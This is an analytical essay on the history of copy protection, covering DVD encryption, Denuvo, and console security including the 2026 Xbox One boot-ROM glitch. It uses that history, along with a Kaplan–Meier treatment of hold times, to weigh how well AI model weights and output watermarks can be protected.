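# What the history of copy protection predicts about protecting AI model weights and watermarking AI outputs

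## What is being protected, and who is trying to copy it?

Copy protection is any technical measure meant to stop people from copying or using a digital good without permission. For example, some 1980s programs would not start unless the original floppy disk was in the drive. Sellers began to want such measures in the 1970s, when small computers created a mass market for software. *Copyright and DRM* (Anderson, 2020) recounts that Bill Gates complained in a 1976 open letter that fewer than one in ten microcomputer users had paid for Microsoft's version of the programming language BASIC. Record companies, film studios and pay-television operators faced similar problems. AI developers now face it in two forms. They want to stop others from copying their trained models, and some also put hidden marks in the text, pictures and sound their models produce and want those marks to stay readable.

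Digital files are hard to protect because they are strings of numbers, which can be copied without loss. A cassette recorded from another cassette loses some sound quality, and a copy of that copy loses more, which limited home taping. *The Digital Dilemma* (National Academies, 2000) described digital copies as "perfect replicas, each a seed for further perfect copies". Over a network, one copy can supply everybody, and the report described publishers' worst fear as selling exactly one. A seller also cannot simply forbid machines to copy, because computers have to copy to work. A computer runs a program by copying it from disk to memory, and shows a web page by copying it from somewhere else.

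Digital rights management, or DRM, is copy protection that ties the use of a file to a licence, usually through encryption and a check on the user's device. For example, it can make a rented film stop playing after two days. In Anderson's description, the seller encrypts the film and supplies a licence separately. The licence lists what the customer may do and contains the key to the film, which is encrypted under a second key unique to that customer. The seller relies on the player software to enforce these limits. The idea is older than online music piracy. *Let's Lock Information Down* (Smith, 2017) traced it to a 1986 patent on metering access to databases, thirteen years before the file-sharing service Napster.

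### The customer holds the key

Ordinary encryption keeps a message from an outsider. The sender and the receiver have a key. An eavesdropper may have the scrambled message and know exactly how the scrambling works, but can't read it without the key.

With DRM, the person who buys a DVD is also the person the seller wants to stop from copying it. Doctorow (2004) made this argument to Microsoft's researchers in *Microsoft Research DRM talk*, speaking for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. To play the film, the customer needs the scrambled film, the unscrambling method and the key, so the seller has to hand over all three. The seller can only hide the key inside the player, which the customer owns and can search for as long as they like.

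IBM had come to a similar view in 1969, when it started to sell software separately from hardware. It relied on the law instead of locks. Smith quotes Watts Humphrey, who worked at IBM, recalling that locks would have been "onerous to our best customers and not effective against clever thieves".

This argument establishes that somebody can break the protection, but not how soon. The interval that matters is the hold time, the time from a product's release to the first public defeat of its protection. People who accepted the same argument disagreed widely about how long that would be. Doctorow, a campaigner trying to talk Microsoft out of DRM, put it at minutes or days and rarely months. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, written two years earlier by Biddle, England and two Microsoft colleagues, put it at months to years for the systems then in use, but noted that those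 systems had protected little that anyone wanted.

Biddle and colleagues also explained why the skill of the average customer hardly matters. They assumed that some users will always get a popular work into copyable form, that people copy what interests them, and that fast networks connect them. If so, one expert is enough, and everyone else needs only to find the expert's copy. The one-off cost is what an attacker spends to find a break, and the per-copy cost is what each further copy or user adds. Biddle and colleagues asked whether a system was "break-once, break everywhere", meaning that knowledge gained from opening one player would open all the others. DVD scrambling had this weakness. Sellers who expected breaks tried to build in renewability, the ability to replace a broken protection in goods already sold or in the next release.

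Films and music are also exposed to the analog hole, which means that customers can re-record anything they can see or hear, regardless of the lock on the file. Biddle and colleagues estimated that doing this to a television broadcast required a video-capture card costing about $100. Software is easier to protect because filming the screen doesn't reproduce the program, and the seller can keep an essential part of the code away from the customer, in a plug-in device called a dongle or on a remote server. Anderson concluded from the experience of the 1980s that sellers who didn't withhold code in this way always lost eventually to "kids with debuggers" (tools for watching a program run step by step).

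Those kids produced cracks, which are altered copies of a protected good with the protection removed or disabled, such as a game with its licence check cut out. A bypass leaves the protection in place but feeds it false answers. One example is a virtual machine, a program that imitates a whole computer, set to report the hardware identity that the protected software expects. Anderson already noted in the 2008 edition of *Copyright and DRM* that such a machine could completely hide the real hardware from a program. Software tied to one computer therefore has to resist both attacks. Biddle and colleagues required that nobody be able to fake the machine's identity or patch out the check. The two attacks spread differently because later users of a crack have almost nothing to do, while every user of a bypass has to set it up.

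American law adds a legal barrier to the technical one. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids circumventing a measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. It also forbids making or supplying tools designed mainly to defeat either access controls or copy controls. It does not forbid defeating a measure that only prevents copying, although the copying itself may infringe copyright, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *A Legal Overview of Section 1201* (2026) explains. The statute's definition of circumvention, printed in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, covers both cracks and bypasses. The statute has exemptions for some activities, including encryption research and security testing.

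### Model weights and watermarks

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who has them can run the model with suitable hardware and software. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites estimates that the weights of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, fill terabytes of storage and cost $78 million to train. It puts the price of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). Like a film, weights are very expensive to produce and cheap to copy, but a model of that size needs far more powerful hardware than the laptop that can play a film. A thief who has the hardware can use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

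Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. RAND points out that guarding particular copies of these open-weight models has no value.

A watermark is a hidden signal in an image, sound, video or text that a detector with the right key can read. For example, a pattern too faint to see can let a detector recognise a picture as AI-made. A forensic watermark differs from copy to copy, so a leaked copy can be traced to its recipient. A studio might mark each preview copy of a film this way. Both kinds protect information about the file but don't prevent copying. The file can circulate freely as long as that information stays with it.

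### Four situations

Attackers on these goods start from very different positions.

| Situation | What the attacker starts with | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| A protected good in the customer's hands, such as a game on a home computer | The locked file, the means of opening it, and unlimited time with both | A copy that works without permission, preferably for everyone |
| A secret on the owner's servers, such as unpublished model weights | No part of the file; perhaps a network connection, a stolen password or a job at the company | The complete file on the attacker's own machines |
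| A service that hands out answers, such as a chatbot | An account, and as many answers as the attacker can pay for | A second model with similar abilities |
| A mark inside a file that anyone may hold, such as a watermarked AI picture | The whole file, already open, and sometimes a detector | A file just as useful in which the detector finds no mark |

The pessimistic argument about copy protection applies to goods in the customer's hands. By "widely distributed", Biddle and colleagues meant mass-market sales to thousands or millions of practically anonymous users. They set aside military, industrial and personal secrets, which few people hold. Weights on a developer's server are a secret of that kind, because a thief must first gain access and the owner can monitor who does. The fate of games therefore doesn't directly predict the fate of weights, but a server isn't safe either. RAND counted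 38 ways of attacking weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in.

If a thief publishes stolen weights, they are no longer secret. Anyone can get a copy, and the owner cannot recall them. A thief who wants a private advantage has every reason to keep quiet, so the public record may never show when the protection failed. Anyone comparing how long protection lasted for games and for weights has to allow for this.

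Moving a product from the customer's machine to a server solved much of the copying problem for ordinary software. Anderson suggested in 2008 that software sold as an online service "may be the ultimate copyright protection", and in 2020 he reported that the industry had converged on that model since the early 2010s. Subscribers get the program's results but never a copy of the program. An accounting package's results are of little help to someone who wants to rebuild it, but an AI model's answers can be used to train another model to acquire similar abilities, which is called distillation. Distillation requires no break-in, and an inexact imitation can still be useful. RAND listed it among its 38 attacks, alongside model extraction, which means working out a model's weights from its responses. Most of the experts RAND consulted agreed that the feasibility of such AI-specific attacks was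 very uncertain.

To defeat a watermark, an attacker has to damage the signal without spoiling the file, and their success depends heavily on whether they can check the result. Biddle and colleagues noted that when many people have the detector, an attacker can easily test whether the mark is gone. Someone trying to remove a forensic watermark from a film can't be sure it is gone, because the publisher can keep the method and the detector private.

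### The attackers

Hobbyists did much of the early cracking. Anderson writes that many removed protection "for sport" and raced to put unprotected versions online after launch. They earned prestige, so a large one-off effort, which would put off anyone working for profit, could make the target more attractive to them. Anderson's 2008 edition adds that unprotected code, by contrast, is "less of a challenge".

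Commercial pirates copy to sell. At one point fakes made up a third of Microsoft Office sales in Germany, and Microsoft traced them to a small plant near Cambridge. According to Anderson, almost all the staff believed they worked for a genuine Microsoft supplier, and the sales team showed off the product to win business from other software companies. Such an operation has premises and a supply chain, so investigators can find it and have the courts close it.

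A rival firm usually wants a product's capabilities for itself and doesn't plan to sell copies. In the mid-1970s, Anderson recalls, the most common software copyright dispute arose when a programmer left for a competitor, whose product then acquired features like those of the former employer's. A rival has more to gain from copying AI. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that a stolen weight file gives its holder a working capability at once, with no further research. A rival can also try distillation, which doesn't require stealing the weights.

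States may want the same file for military or intelligence purposes, and they have resources that no hobbyist has. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use a five-step scale of attackers that RAND drew up in 2024, and each step corresponds to one of RAND's security levels for developers (SL1 to SL5). The lowest step is one person with limited expertise, several days and up to $1,000. The middle step is the equivalent of ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million. It also covers industrial espionage and disgruntled employees, who have less money but are already inside. The highest step is 1,000 specialists working for years with up to $1 billion, legal cover and access to intercepted communications. The lone cracker of a 1980s game would be near the bottom of this scale, so the history of copy protection mostly shows what attackers with few resources achieved when they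 had extensive access to the product.

Ordinary users are the least skilled attackers but by far the most numerous, and many have paid for the thing they are tampering with. Anderson notes that licensed customers often sought out unprotected versions of their own software because these were easier to back up and generally more reliable. Doctorow described a mother of three who tried to tape a *Toy Story* DVD she had bought, so that her children could wreck the tape instead of the disc. The copy protection stopped her, although a gadget costing about $10 would have bypassed it. Someone who has made an illustration with an AI tool and would rather post it without the label is in much the same position. They will not spend a week trying to remove the label, so its survival depends largely on whether someone else has already made removal easy.

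## How long did copy protection hold?

Some protections failed before the product's official release, while the one on the Xbox One games console lasted more than twelve years. The median duration for the fourteen cases below is about six months.

Here, how long a scheme held is measured from the first sale anywhere to its defeat, and a public demonstration counts as a defeat. The table leaves out some famous schemes because one of these dates is missing. According to *Copyright and DRM*, sellers in the 1980s hid essential code in a part of the hard disk that they had falsely marked as faulty, so that ordinary copying programs skipped it. Others shipped a master floppy disk with holes burnt into it by laser. Dongles ranged from a plug with a serial number inside to devices that did part of the program's computing. *Copyright and DRM* gives no release and defeat dates for individual products,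 so none of these schemes is in the table. Simple disc checks on PC games are missing for the same reason. Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* reports that someone with middling skills could get past one in an afternoon, but the time needed to break a check doesn't show how long a product stayed safe after its first sale.

It is hard to measure how long copy protection held for streaming. In January 2019 the researcher David Buchanan announced that he had broken the weakest, software-only tier of Widevine, the Google system that protects video in many browsers and phones. Google regularly replaces that software on customers' devices, so it isn't clear which release to count from.

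| Protection | Released | First public defeat | Hold time | Kind of defeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVD encryption (CSS) | November 1996 | October 1999 | Nearly 3 years | Program that unscrambled discs for anyone |
| Xbox | November 2001 | May 2002 | 6 months | Published account of how to read the console's secret key |
| StarForce, on the PC game *Splinter Cell: Chaos Theory* | March 2005 | May 2006 | 424 days | Crack |
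| Sony BMG's XCP music CDs | 2005 | October 2003, on an earlier scheme | None | Known weakness in how the software started |
| Xbox 360 | November 2005 | Spring 2006 | About half a year | Altered disc drive that accepted copied games |
| AACS encryption (HD DVD, then Blu-ray) | March 2006 | December 2006 | 9 months | Program that needed a key for each film |
| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | January 2010 | 3 years 2 months | Control of the system, at first without copied games |
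| SecuROM, on the PC game *Spore* | September 2008 | 4 days before release | Less than none | Crack |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | March 2026 | 12 years 4 months | Demonstration on the original 2013 model |
| Denuvo, first version (*FIFA 15*) | September 2014 | December 2014 | Just over 2 months | Crack |
| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | December 2017 | Nearly 10 months | Demonstration; an unpatchable flaw became public in April 2018 |
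| Denuvo with VMProtect (*Assassin's Creed Origins*) | October 2017 | February 2018 | 3 months | Crack |
| Nvidia's mining limiter (RTX 3060) | February 2021 | March 2021 | Under 3 weeks | Nvidia's own test driver left the limit out |
| Denuvo, 2026 version (*Resident Evil Requiem*) | February 2026 | Same day | Hours | Bypass; a crack took just over a month |

How long copy protection held could vary widely, even between similar products. The publishers of the two older PC games, *Splinter Cell* and *Spore*, both bought their protection from specialist firms, and the group Reloaded cracked both games. Reloaded took more than a year to crack *Splinter Cell* but released a cracked copy of *Spore* before the game reached shops.

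Sony BMG's XCP copy protection never held in any useful sense, because a way around it was known before the discs shipped. XCP was a program on the CD that Windows launched automatically and that then interfered with copying. In 2003, Alex Halderman, a graduate student at Princeton, showed that an earlier music CD relied on the same automatic launch, so a computer that didn't launch the program could copy the disc freely. Sony BMG recalled the XCP discs in November 2005, after the researcher Mark Russinovich found that the program hid itself on customers' computers.

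Nvidia's limiter restricted use rather than copying. It slowed the graphics card down when the owner mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released software that disabled the limiter on that card, but the company revised the limiter for cards it sold from May 2021. Miners did not get full speed out of those cards until May 2022, so the revised version held for about a year.

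Hold times for consoles need similar care, because a console's protections do several jobs. On the Xbox 360, copied games came first. Hackers altered the disc drive so that it reported a copied disc as genuine, but the console still refused to run unauthorised programs. A way to run those was demonstrated in December 2006 and fully disclosed two months later. On the PlayStation 3, the order was reversed. George Hotz published a way into the system in January 2010, and a device for playing copied games went on sale that August. Measured by piracy alone, the PlayStation 3's protection held for 3 years and 9 months.

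### Denuvo, 2014 to 2026

Denuvo has the fullest record of any copy protection because players keep public lists of which games have been cracked. Denuvo is an Austrian company that grew out of the Sony unit behind SecuROM. Game publishers buy its Anti-Tamper software and build it into their PC releases. When a customer first starts the game, the software takes a fingerprint of the PC, contacts Denuvo's servers and receives a token that works only on that machine. Later checks compare the token with the hardware. Denuvo mixes those checks into the game's code and runs parts of that code inside a private virtual machine, which makes the program much harder to follow.

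*FIFA 15* was the first game to use Denuvo, in September 2014. On 1 December the Chinese group 3DM announced that it had broken the protection, and its crack of *Dragon Age: Inquisition* appeared about two weeks after that game went on sale. Denuvo therefore lasted more than two months counting from *FIFA 15*, or two weeks counting from *Dragon Age*. Accounts of this episode, including one in Tom's Hardware, usually say it lasted about a month, which is roughly how long the cracking took. Even a month of work was extraordinary at the time.

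Denuvo then upgraded the product, and some of the most skilled crackers believed they were losing. In January 2016 3DM's founder, who goes by Bird Sister, gave up on cracking *Just Cause 3* and warned that there might soon be no free games left to play. 3DM stopped cracking games for a year to see whether sales would change. Tom's Hardware estimated that the upgrade gave Denuvo about a year and a half of immunity, although the Italian group CPY cracked *Rise of the Tomb Raider* in August 2016, about half a year after its release.

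They were wrong within two years. By October 2017 crackers were beating Denuvo within hours, and *FIFA 18*, *Total War: Warhammer II*, *Middle-earth: Shadow of War* and *South Park: The Fractured but Whole* were all cracked on their release dates. Publishers responded by adding more layers of protection. Ubisoft added a second security tool, VMProtect, and its own licence system to *Assassin's Creed Origins*, which took CPY three months to crack. TechPowerUp's *Denuvo Responds to 4.8 Bypass with Updated 5.0 Protection* reported that Denuvo had quietly prepared a new version before CPY beat the old one. A rival cracker, Voksi, called it 5.0 instead of 4.9 because so much had changed.

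Over the next two years, publishers' release arrangements contributed as much as cracking skill to several defeats. *Hitman 2* was cracked three days before its official release because customers who ordered early already had it. *Rage 2* went on sale with Denuvo in one online shop and without it in the publisher's own, so pirates had an unprotected copy immediately. Other games, including *Devil May Cry 5* and *Metro Exodus*, were cracked within a week of their release in 2019.

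After that, very few cracks appeared. Between 2020 and 2025 apparently only two people were working on Denuvo, first Empress and then voices38, both anonymous. Tom's Hardware describes their pace as steady but slow. Most protected games stayed uncracked, and the rest were cracked well after release. Denuvo had also improved its product in the meantime, so the effects of the improvement and the shortage of crackers are hard to separate. With so few people at work, a long hold time could simply mean that neither of them had tried to crack the game yet. Empress announced her retirement in late 2025, citing poor health and disillusionment with the piracy scene.

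#### The hypervisor bypass

In December 2025 a group called MKDev demonstrated a bypass of Denuvo on *Persona 5 Royal*. The bypass used a hypervisor, a program that runs beneath the operating system, to intercept Denuvo's hardware checks and return the expected answers. MKDev documented the method, and others, mainly a group called DenuvOwO, applied it to one game after another.

The bypass method placed a much greater burden on each user than a crack did. Users had to switch off important Windows security features and let an anonymous group's software run with more power than Windows itself. Popular distributors of pirated games refused to carry these releases until a newer version of the method required less of users. However, each new game took very little one-off work to bypass. TechSpot contrasted the method with voices38's conventional crack of *Doom: The Dark Ages*, which had been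 complex and slow. Bypassing *Resident Evil Requiem* took about an hour, and a bypassed copy of *Crimson Desert* was circulating on its launch day. A bypassed copy of *Pragmata* appeared two days before launch, according to PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow*.

Conventional cracking also continued. Outlook Respawn's *Is Denuvo's Anti-Piracy Era Coming to an End* reported that voices38 needed just over a month to remove Denuvo from *Resident Evil Requiem*, the first 2026 game to lose it completely. The game therefore has two hold times, because players willing to weaken their PC's defences could pirate it on the first day, while others had to wait until spring.

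On 27 April 2026, a community list of Denuvo games that nobody had yet cracked or bypassed reached zero. Some headlines claimed more than that. Techdirt's *With Denuvo Completely Defeated, 2K Turns To Annoying Online Check In Requirement* points out that the list excludes games that need a connection to an online server. The list also excludes virtual-reality games and counts a bypass as a defeat, so for many of the games counted as defeated, the protection still worked against anyone unwilling to install a hypervisor.

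Irdeto, the security firm that has owned Denuvo since 2018, was already working on a countermeasure. At the end of March its head of communications, Daniel Butschek, promised updated versions that would not slow games down. The company also said it would not run its own software beneath the operating system to counter the bypass there. TechSpot said DenuvOwO took a few days instead of hours to get past the protection on the *Mega Man Star Force Legacy Collection*, which may have been an early sign of the update.

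A second countermeasure used Denuvo's servers. The publisher 2K Games reportedly added a compulsory online check every 14 days to *NBA 2K25*, *NBA 2K26* and *Marvel's Midnight Suns*. Previously, these games had contacted Denuvo only at first launch and after hardware or software changes. Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo has been cracked in all single-player games it previously protected* explained that the check defeats the bypass because a hypervisor can misreport what is inside the PC but can't produce a fresh reply from a server the pirate doesn't control. Somebody would have to remove the check from the game, which means a full crack. The check also affects paying customers, who can be locked out if they travel without a connection or if the servers fail. Several Denuvo games stopped working in November 2021, reportedly because the company had let one of its domain names expire.

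Neither measure stopped the losses. In May voices38 cracked *Lego Batman: Legacy of the Dark Knight* on its launch day, the first full crack that fast since *Hitman 2* in 2018. In July DenuvOwO and a developer called LinUwUx released a Linux version of the bypass that needed no hypervisor on recent processors, and testers reported that it worked with 173 games. By September voices38 had published five cracks in a single day.

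#### The lawsuit and after

Denuvo sued the cracker voices38 in the Northern District of California on 14 September 2026. Van der Sar, who reported the case for the piracy-news site TorrentFreak in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*, believed it was Denuvo's first against a cracker in an American court. Denuvo accuses voices38 of defeating the protection on 26 games, from *FIFA 20* to *Resident Evil Requiem*. It doesn't own the copyright in any of them, so it can't sue for infringement. It relies instead on the American ban on circumvention, which lets anyone harmed by circumvention bring a claim. It wants damages and an order that also covers future games. The list of 26 was already out of date on the day of filing, because voices38 had released more cracks in the preceding weeks.

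The lawsuit's first visible effect was on people Denuvo had not sued. On 27 September reports spread that DenuvOwO had disbanded, and TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026) said a member had cited legal action as a concern. Sobiraj (2026), in *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*, credited the group with more than 60 games. Tagliaferri (2026) reported in *Causa di Irdeto, DenuvOwO chiude i battenti* that a forum that had often been the first to carry its releases had removed the links and banned some of its members. Tagliaferri expected others to reproduce the work fairly easily because it relied on common open-source tools. RUNE, a long-established group, had also just published a trial crack of *Assassin's Creed Mirage* that removed both Denuvo and VMProtect.

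Denuvo has had less success identifying its actual target, voices38. It first asked Discord, Reddit and Valve, which runs the Steam game shop, for help. Van der Sar's *Denuvo Asks Court to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Reveals Crypto Transactions* reports that Valve and Reddit declined without a legal order and Discord didn't answer. The court approved subpoenas on 16 October, but the responses didn't give Denuvo a name or an address for voices38. According to Van der Sar's *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto*, Discord could supply only a record of a deleted account, and Reddit replied with eleven objections and no data. Valve handed over records for seven accounts, which had seven email addresses, differing billing names and traces leading to countries from Germany to Kazakhstan.

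In late November the company asked the court for another 90 days. It wants to pursue the email providers and internet companies behind the accounts, and is considering cryptocurrency records and a private site where voices38 distributes releases. Voices38 had cracked *Atomfall* in October and *Phantom Blade Zero* a few days before that request became public. The lawsuit appears to have shut down the group that defeated the protection fastest, but voices38, whom it names, has continued cracking games.

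### How to read hold times

A list of cracked games and the number of days each one lasted leaves out every game that nobody has cracked yet. If a game came out ten months ago and is still uncracked, its hold time is unknown but is at least ten months. Statisticians call this a censored observation. Omitting such games biases the estimated hold time downwards, because the strongest protections are the most likely to be missing.

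Suppose a company has released ten protected games. Crackers broke five of them after 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 months. The other five remain unbroken after 6, 10, 12, 18 and 24 months on sale. Counting only the broken games gives a median hold time of 3 months.

The usual remedy is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which statisticians developed for medical trials in which some patients are still alive when the study ends. At each break it asks what share of the games still under observation survived, and multiplies those shares together:

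| Month of break | Unbroken games observed up to then | Share that survived this break | Estimated share still holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 2 | 9 | 8/9 | 80% |
| 3 | 8 | 7/8 | 70% |
| 5 | 7 | 6/7 | 60% |
| 8 | 5 | 4/5 | 48% |

The number of games under observation drops from seven to five between the last two rows because one game's protection was broken at month 5 and another game has been on sale for only six months. The newer game counts as unbroken until month 6 and then leaves the calculation. The estimated share of games still protected first falls below half at month 8, so the median is 8 months. Leaving out the unbroken games had given a median of less than 4 months.

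The Xbox One has a similar effect on the fourteen cases in the main table. It was still unbroken in February 2026, so a list of defeated systems would have omitted it. Without it, the median hold time stays near six months, but the average falls from about 19 months to under 10. The list would also lack the most informative case for judging how long the best protection can last.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes that games not yet cracked are as likely to be cracked next month as other games of the same age. That is often false, because crackers choose their targets. Anderson describes a retail stock-control program he worked on in 1981 that stopped every few months and displayed a fault number and a request to call technical support. The fault number was the customer's encrypted licence serial number, and a caller who gave the right company name got a password for the next few months. A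 customer who understood the trick could have beaten it easily, but it worked well, mostly because the person who saw the message was a junior clerk who simply rang the office. In a case like that, a long hold time reflects a lack of interest in breaking the protection. The virtual-reality games missing from the April 2026 list could be another example, since few people would play the cracked copies.

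Some publishers have removed Denuvo from their games, either on or around release day, as with *Doom Eternal*, or later, as with *Monster Hunter World*. Often a crack or an unprotected version was already available. Where neither was, the game should count as unbroken up to the removal date, because we can't know how much longer the protection would have held.

Secret breaks make protections seem to have lasted longer than they did. Two teams independently found the flaw in the Switch's start-up code, and both kept it private for some time before it became public in April 2018. Both meant to publish eventually, whereas someone exploiting the flaw for private gain would have kept it secret. Every hold time in the table is therefore an upper limit on how long the protection kept out the most capable attackers.

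"Broken" can also refer to either a first demonstration or a tool that ordinary players use widely. MKDev's demonstration in December 2025 covered one game and interested mainly specialists, and others took months to turn it into a widely used tool. The tool's date matters more to publishers, because the tool is what loses them sales, while a company checking whether its design is sound should use the demonstration's date. Comparing one product's demonstration with another's mass-market tool can make the first product look much weaker than it is. The people who keep the lists also have a stake in the result. The announcement that there were no Denuvo games left to crack came from a pirate forum whose members were congratulating each other.

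Hold times are also not fully independent, because one new method can break many games at once. The hypervisor bypass led to cracks of games from many different years within a few months. A 2021 game cracked in spring 2026 would have a hold time of about five years, and a 2026 game would have one of hours, though the same method broke both. Dozens of the listed hold times therefore reflect a single discovery. Before December 2025, the older game's publisher could have pointed to more than four years without a crack, but nobody could have predicted the bypass from that record.

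## Why did some protections last?

Microsoft's Xbox One and Sony's PlayStation 4 went on sale a week apart in November 2013. Kotaku's *The ‘Unhackable’ Xbox One Has Finally Been Hacked, 12 Years After Release* reports that hackers had broken the PlayStation 4's restrictions by 2016, a decade before anyone publicly defeated the Xbox One's start-up code.

Five things could explain a gap like that. The seller may control the hardware, be able to replace whatever breaks, or keep part of the product on its own servers. Attackers may have little reason to try, or very few of them may have the skill. The Xbox One is a good first test because a Microsoft engineer who worked on its security and the researcher who broke it have both explained their work publicly.

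### How Microsoft designed the Xbox One

Tony Chen moved to Xbox security in 2011 and worked on the console with the chip company AMD, according to Microsoft's profile *Tony Chen*. In his 2019 security conference talk, *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, he said that hackers had modified every earlier games console to enable piracy, but that the Xbox One and the PlayStation 4 had both escaped this for almost six years. His claim about the PlayStation 4 is hard to reconcile with the date Kotaku gives for that console.

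Console makers typically sell the machine for less than it costs to build and earn the money back on games. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), an account of Chen's talk at another conference that autumn, reports that Microsoft therefore aimed to make modifying a console cost more than ten games, or about $600. Microsoft did not try to stop people who would spend thousands of dollars on the tools chip manufacturers use.

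That target works only if every owner has to pay the cost, not just the first expert. The console therefore had to be very hard to break into with software alone, so that an attacker would have to work on each machine separately.

The designers trusted only the main processor chip, whose circuits were too small for an attacker to alter at a reasonable cost. They assumed that the owner could replace any other part with an imitation, and could read or change any signal between parts. Microsoft had learned this from the Xbox 360, whose disc drives people had altered, and from the first Xbox, whose secret key a student had read from the wiring between two chips.

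When an Xbox One starts, a small security processor inside the main chip runs first. It executes the boot ROM, a short program that the factory built permanently into the silicon. The boot ROM checks Microsoft's digital signature on the next program, records a fingerprint of it and runs it. That program checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. Each stage can access only the keys it needs, and those keys become inaccessible when the next stage begins, so an attacker who takes over a later stage can't read the master key.

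Microsoft was equally cautious elsewhere in the machine. One-way fuses in the chip stop the owner from going back to an older software version with a known flaw. The core of the operating system sits in read-only files, which updates replace whole, so a restart removes any tampering. The processor decrypts a game, then encrypts it again under a different key before putting it in memory, so anyone who taps the memory gets only encrypted data.

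Microsoft could also replace almost all of this software after selling the console. Markus Gaasedelen, who broke the boot code, described every layer above it as disposable in *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the abstract for his talk at the RE//verse conference. Microsoft signed the layers separately and tied them to a changing set of keys, so breaking one version didn't let an attacker decrypt later updates or games.

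Attackers did find flaws in those upper layers, including one in the Edge web browser. According to XboxOneResearch's *FAQ*, written by hobbyists who study the console, the Edge flaw wasn't useful because the browser would connect to a network only if the console was signed in to Xbox Live, Microsoft's online service, and Xbox Live required the latest update. Owners couldn't stay on a vulnerable version and exploit it offline.

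Another exploit got further, and people used it to extract unencrypted games before 2026. A contributor to that exploit wrote on Hacker News that it still wasn't a proper hack of the console because it didn't compromise the base operating system. The Xbox One's long hold time therefore applies to its boot code, and some of the games it was meant to protect leaked earlier.

#### The 2026 break

Gaasedelen attacked the boot ROM, the one important program that Microsoft could not update. He used voltage glitches, which are brief drops in a chip's power supply that make it skip or misread an instruction. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* reports that he needed two glitches during a single start-up. The first stopped the chip from switching on its memory protection, and the second diverted it to code he supplied.

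Each glitch worked about once in a hundred attempts, so the pair worked about once in ten thousand. Finding settings that worked that often took millions of runs. Microsoft had added random delays to disrupt an attacker's timing. It had also disabled the connections engineers normally use to monitor a chip, so Gaasedelen had to infer what the chip was doing from its power use and other faint signals.

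The attack gave complete control of the console, including the ability to decrypt its games, and no update can block it. However, anyone repeating it must modify the console's circuit board, and Microsoft had aimed to make attackers do that kind of work on each machine. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft’s ‘unhackable’ Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'* suggests that someone could now build an add-on chip to automate the glitches, which would make the attack easier.

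The attack works only on the 2013 model. Microsoft had already strengthened its later hardware. *Hardening With Hardware* (Weston, 2018) lists protection against glitches among the features of the Xbox One X. Although Microsoft couldn't repair the chips it had already sold, it could build better ones into new consoles.

Attackers also broke the Nintendo Switch through start-up code that its maker couldn't replace, and its protection lasted less than ten months. The code had an ordinary programming error in how it handled USB data. The Xbox One's boot ROM held only about 19 kilobytes of code, which Microsoft had reviewed heavily, and Gaasedelen had to disturb the chip's power to make it misbehave. Both companies controlled their hardware, so control of the hardware alone can't explain why the Xbox One lasted about fifteen times as long.

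### Did anyone want to break it?

Xbox One owners can also legally run their own software on the console. According to Microsoft's *Xbox Developer Mode activation*, any console bought in a shop can switch into Developer Mode, which lets the owner install and test programs but not play retail games. XboxOneResearch explains that the console loads a different set of keys in this mode. The keys that decrypt retail games are absent, so a hobbyist who finds a flaw in Developer Mode hasn't found a way to copy games.

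Developer Mode may have weakened the kind of alliance that broke the first Xbox. Some of that console's attackers wanted to run Linux, some wanted to write their own games, and others wanted games for free. They all had to defeat the same lock, so each group benefited from the others' work. In a post on Bunnie Studios, console hackers recounted a talk Microsoft had invited them to give, in which they told the company that locking out home-made software would never work. They believed it had listened. A Hacker News commenter recalled a Microsoft developer saying Developer Mode was meant to separate hobbyists from pirates, but this is one anonymous person's memory.

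Kotaku, drawing on the video maker Modern Vintage Gamer, suggested that Developer Mode probably removed the motivation to hack the console, because most people who want to hack a console want to run emulators, which play games made for older machines. Windows Central's *The original Xbox One has reportedly been jailbroken* also reported that parts of the Xbox community considered hacking unnecessary.

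This is probably not the full explanation, because Dev Mode arrived late. Microsoft promised it before the console's launch, but MCV's *Early preview build of Dev Mode out now* reported that it failed to appear for years. The preview arrived in March 2016, 28 months after the console did. By then the Xbox One's protection had lasted longer than that of the first Xbox or the Xbox 360, and longer than the Switch's later would. Some hobbyists may have waited for Dev Mode, but nobody has shown that they did.

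Pirates also had less reason to attack the Xbox One than other systems. The PlayStation 4 outsold it by two to one, and most Xbox One games were also available for PCs, often in better quality. One Hacker News commenter concluded that Microsoft's best defence was a console that "nobody cared enough about to hack". Another replied that the people who had broken the Xbox 360's security badly wanted to attack the Xbox One too, but "were just outgunned".

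Neither commenter offered evidence, but there is some. The browser flaw and the leaked games show that capable people did try. Gaasedelen finished his hack after newer consoles had replaced the Xbox One, when pirated games for it had little value. Woods reports in *The Xbox One, Once Dubbed Microsoft’s “Most Secure Product Ever”* that Gaasedelen called hacking new consoles a "rite of passage". Developer Mode does not give an attacker the prestige of being first. Low interest probably lengthened the Xbox One's hold time, but the size of the effect is unknown because there is no public count of the people who tried or the hours they spent.

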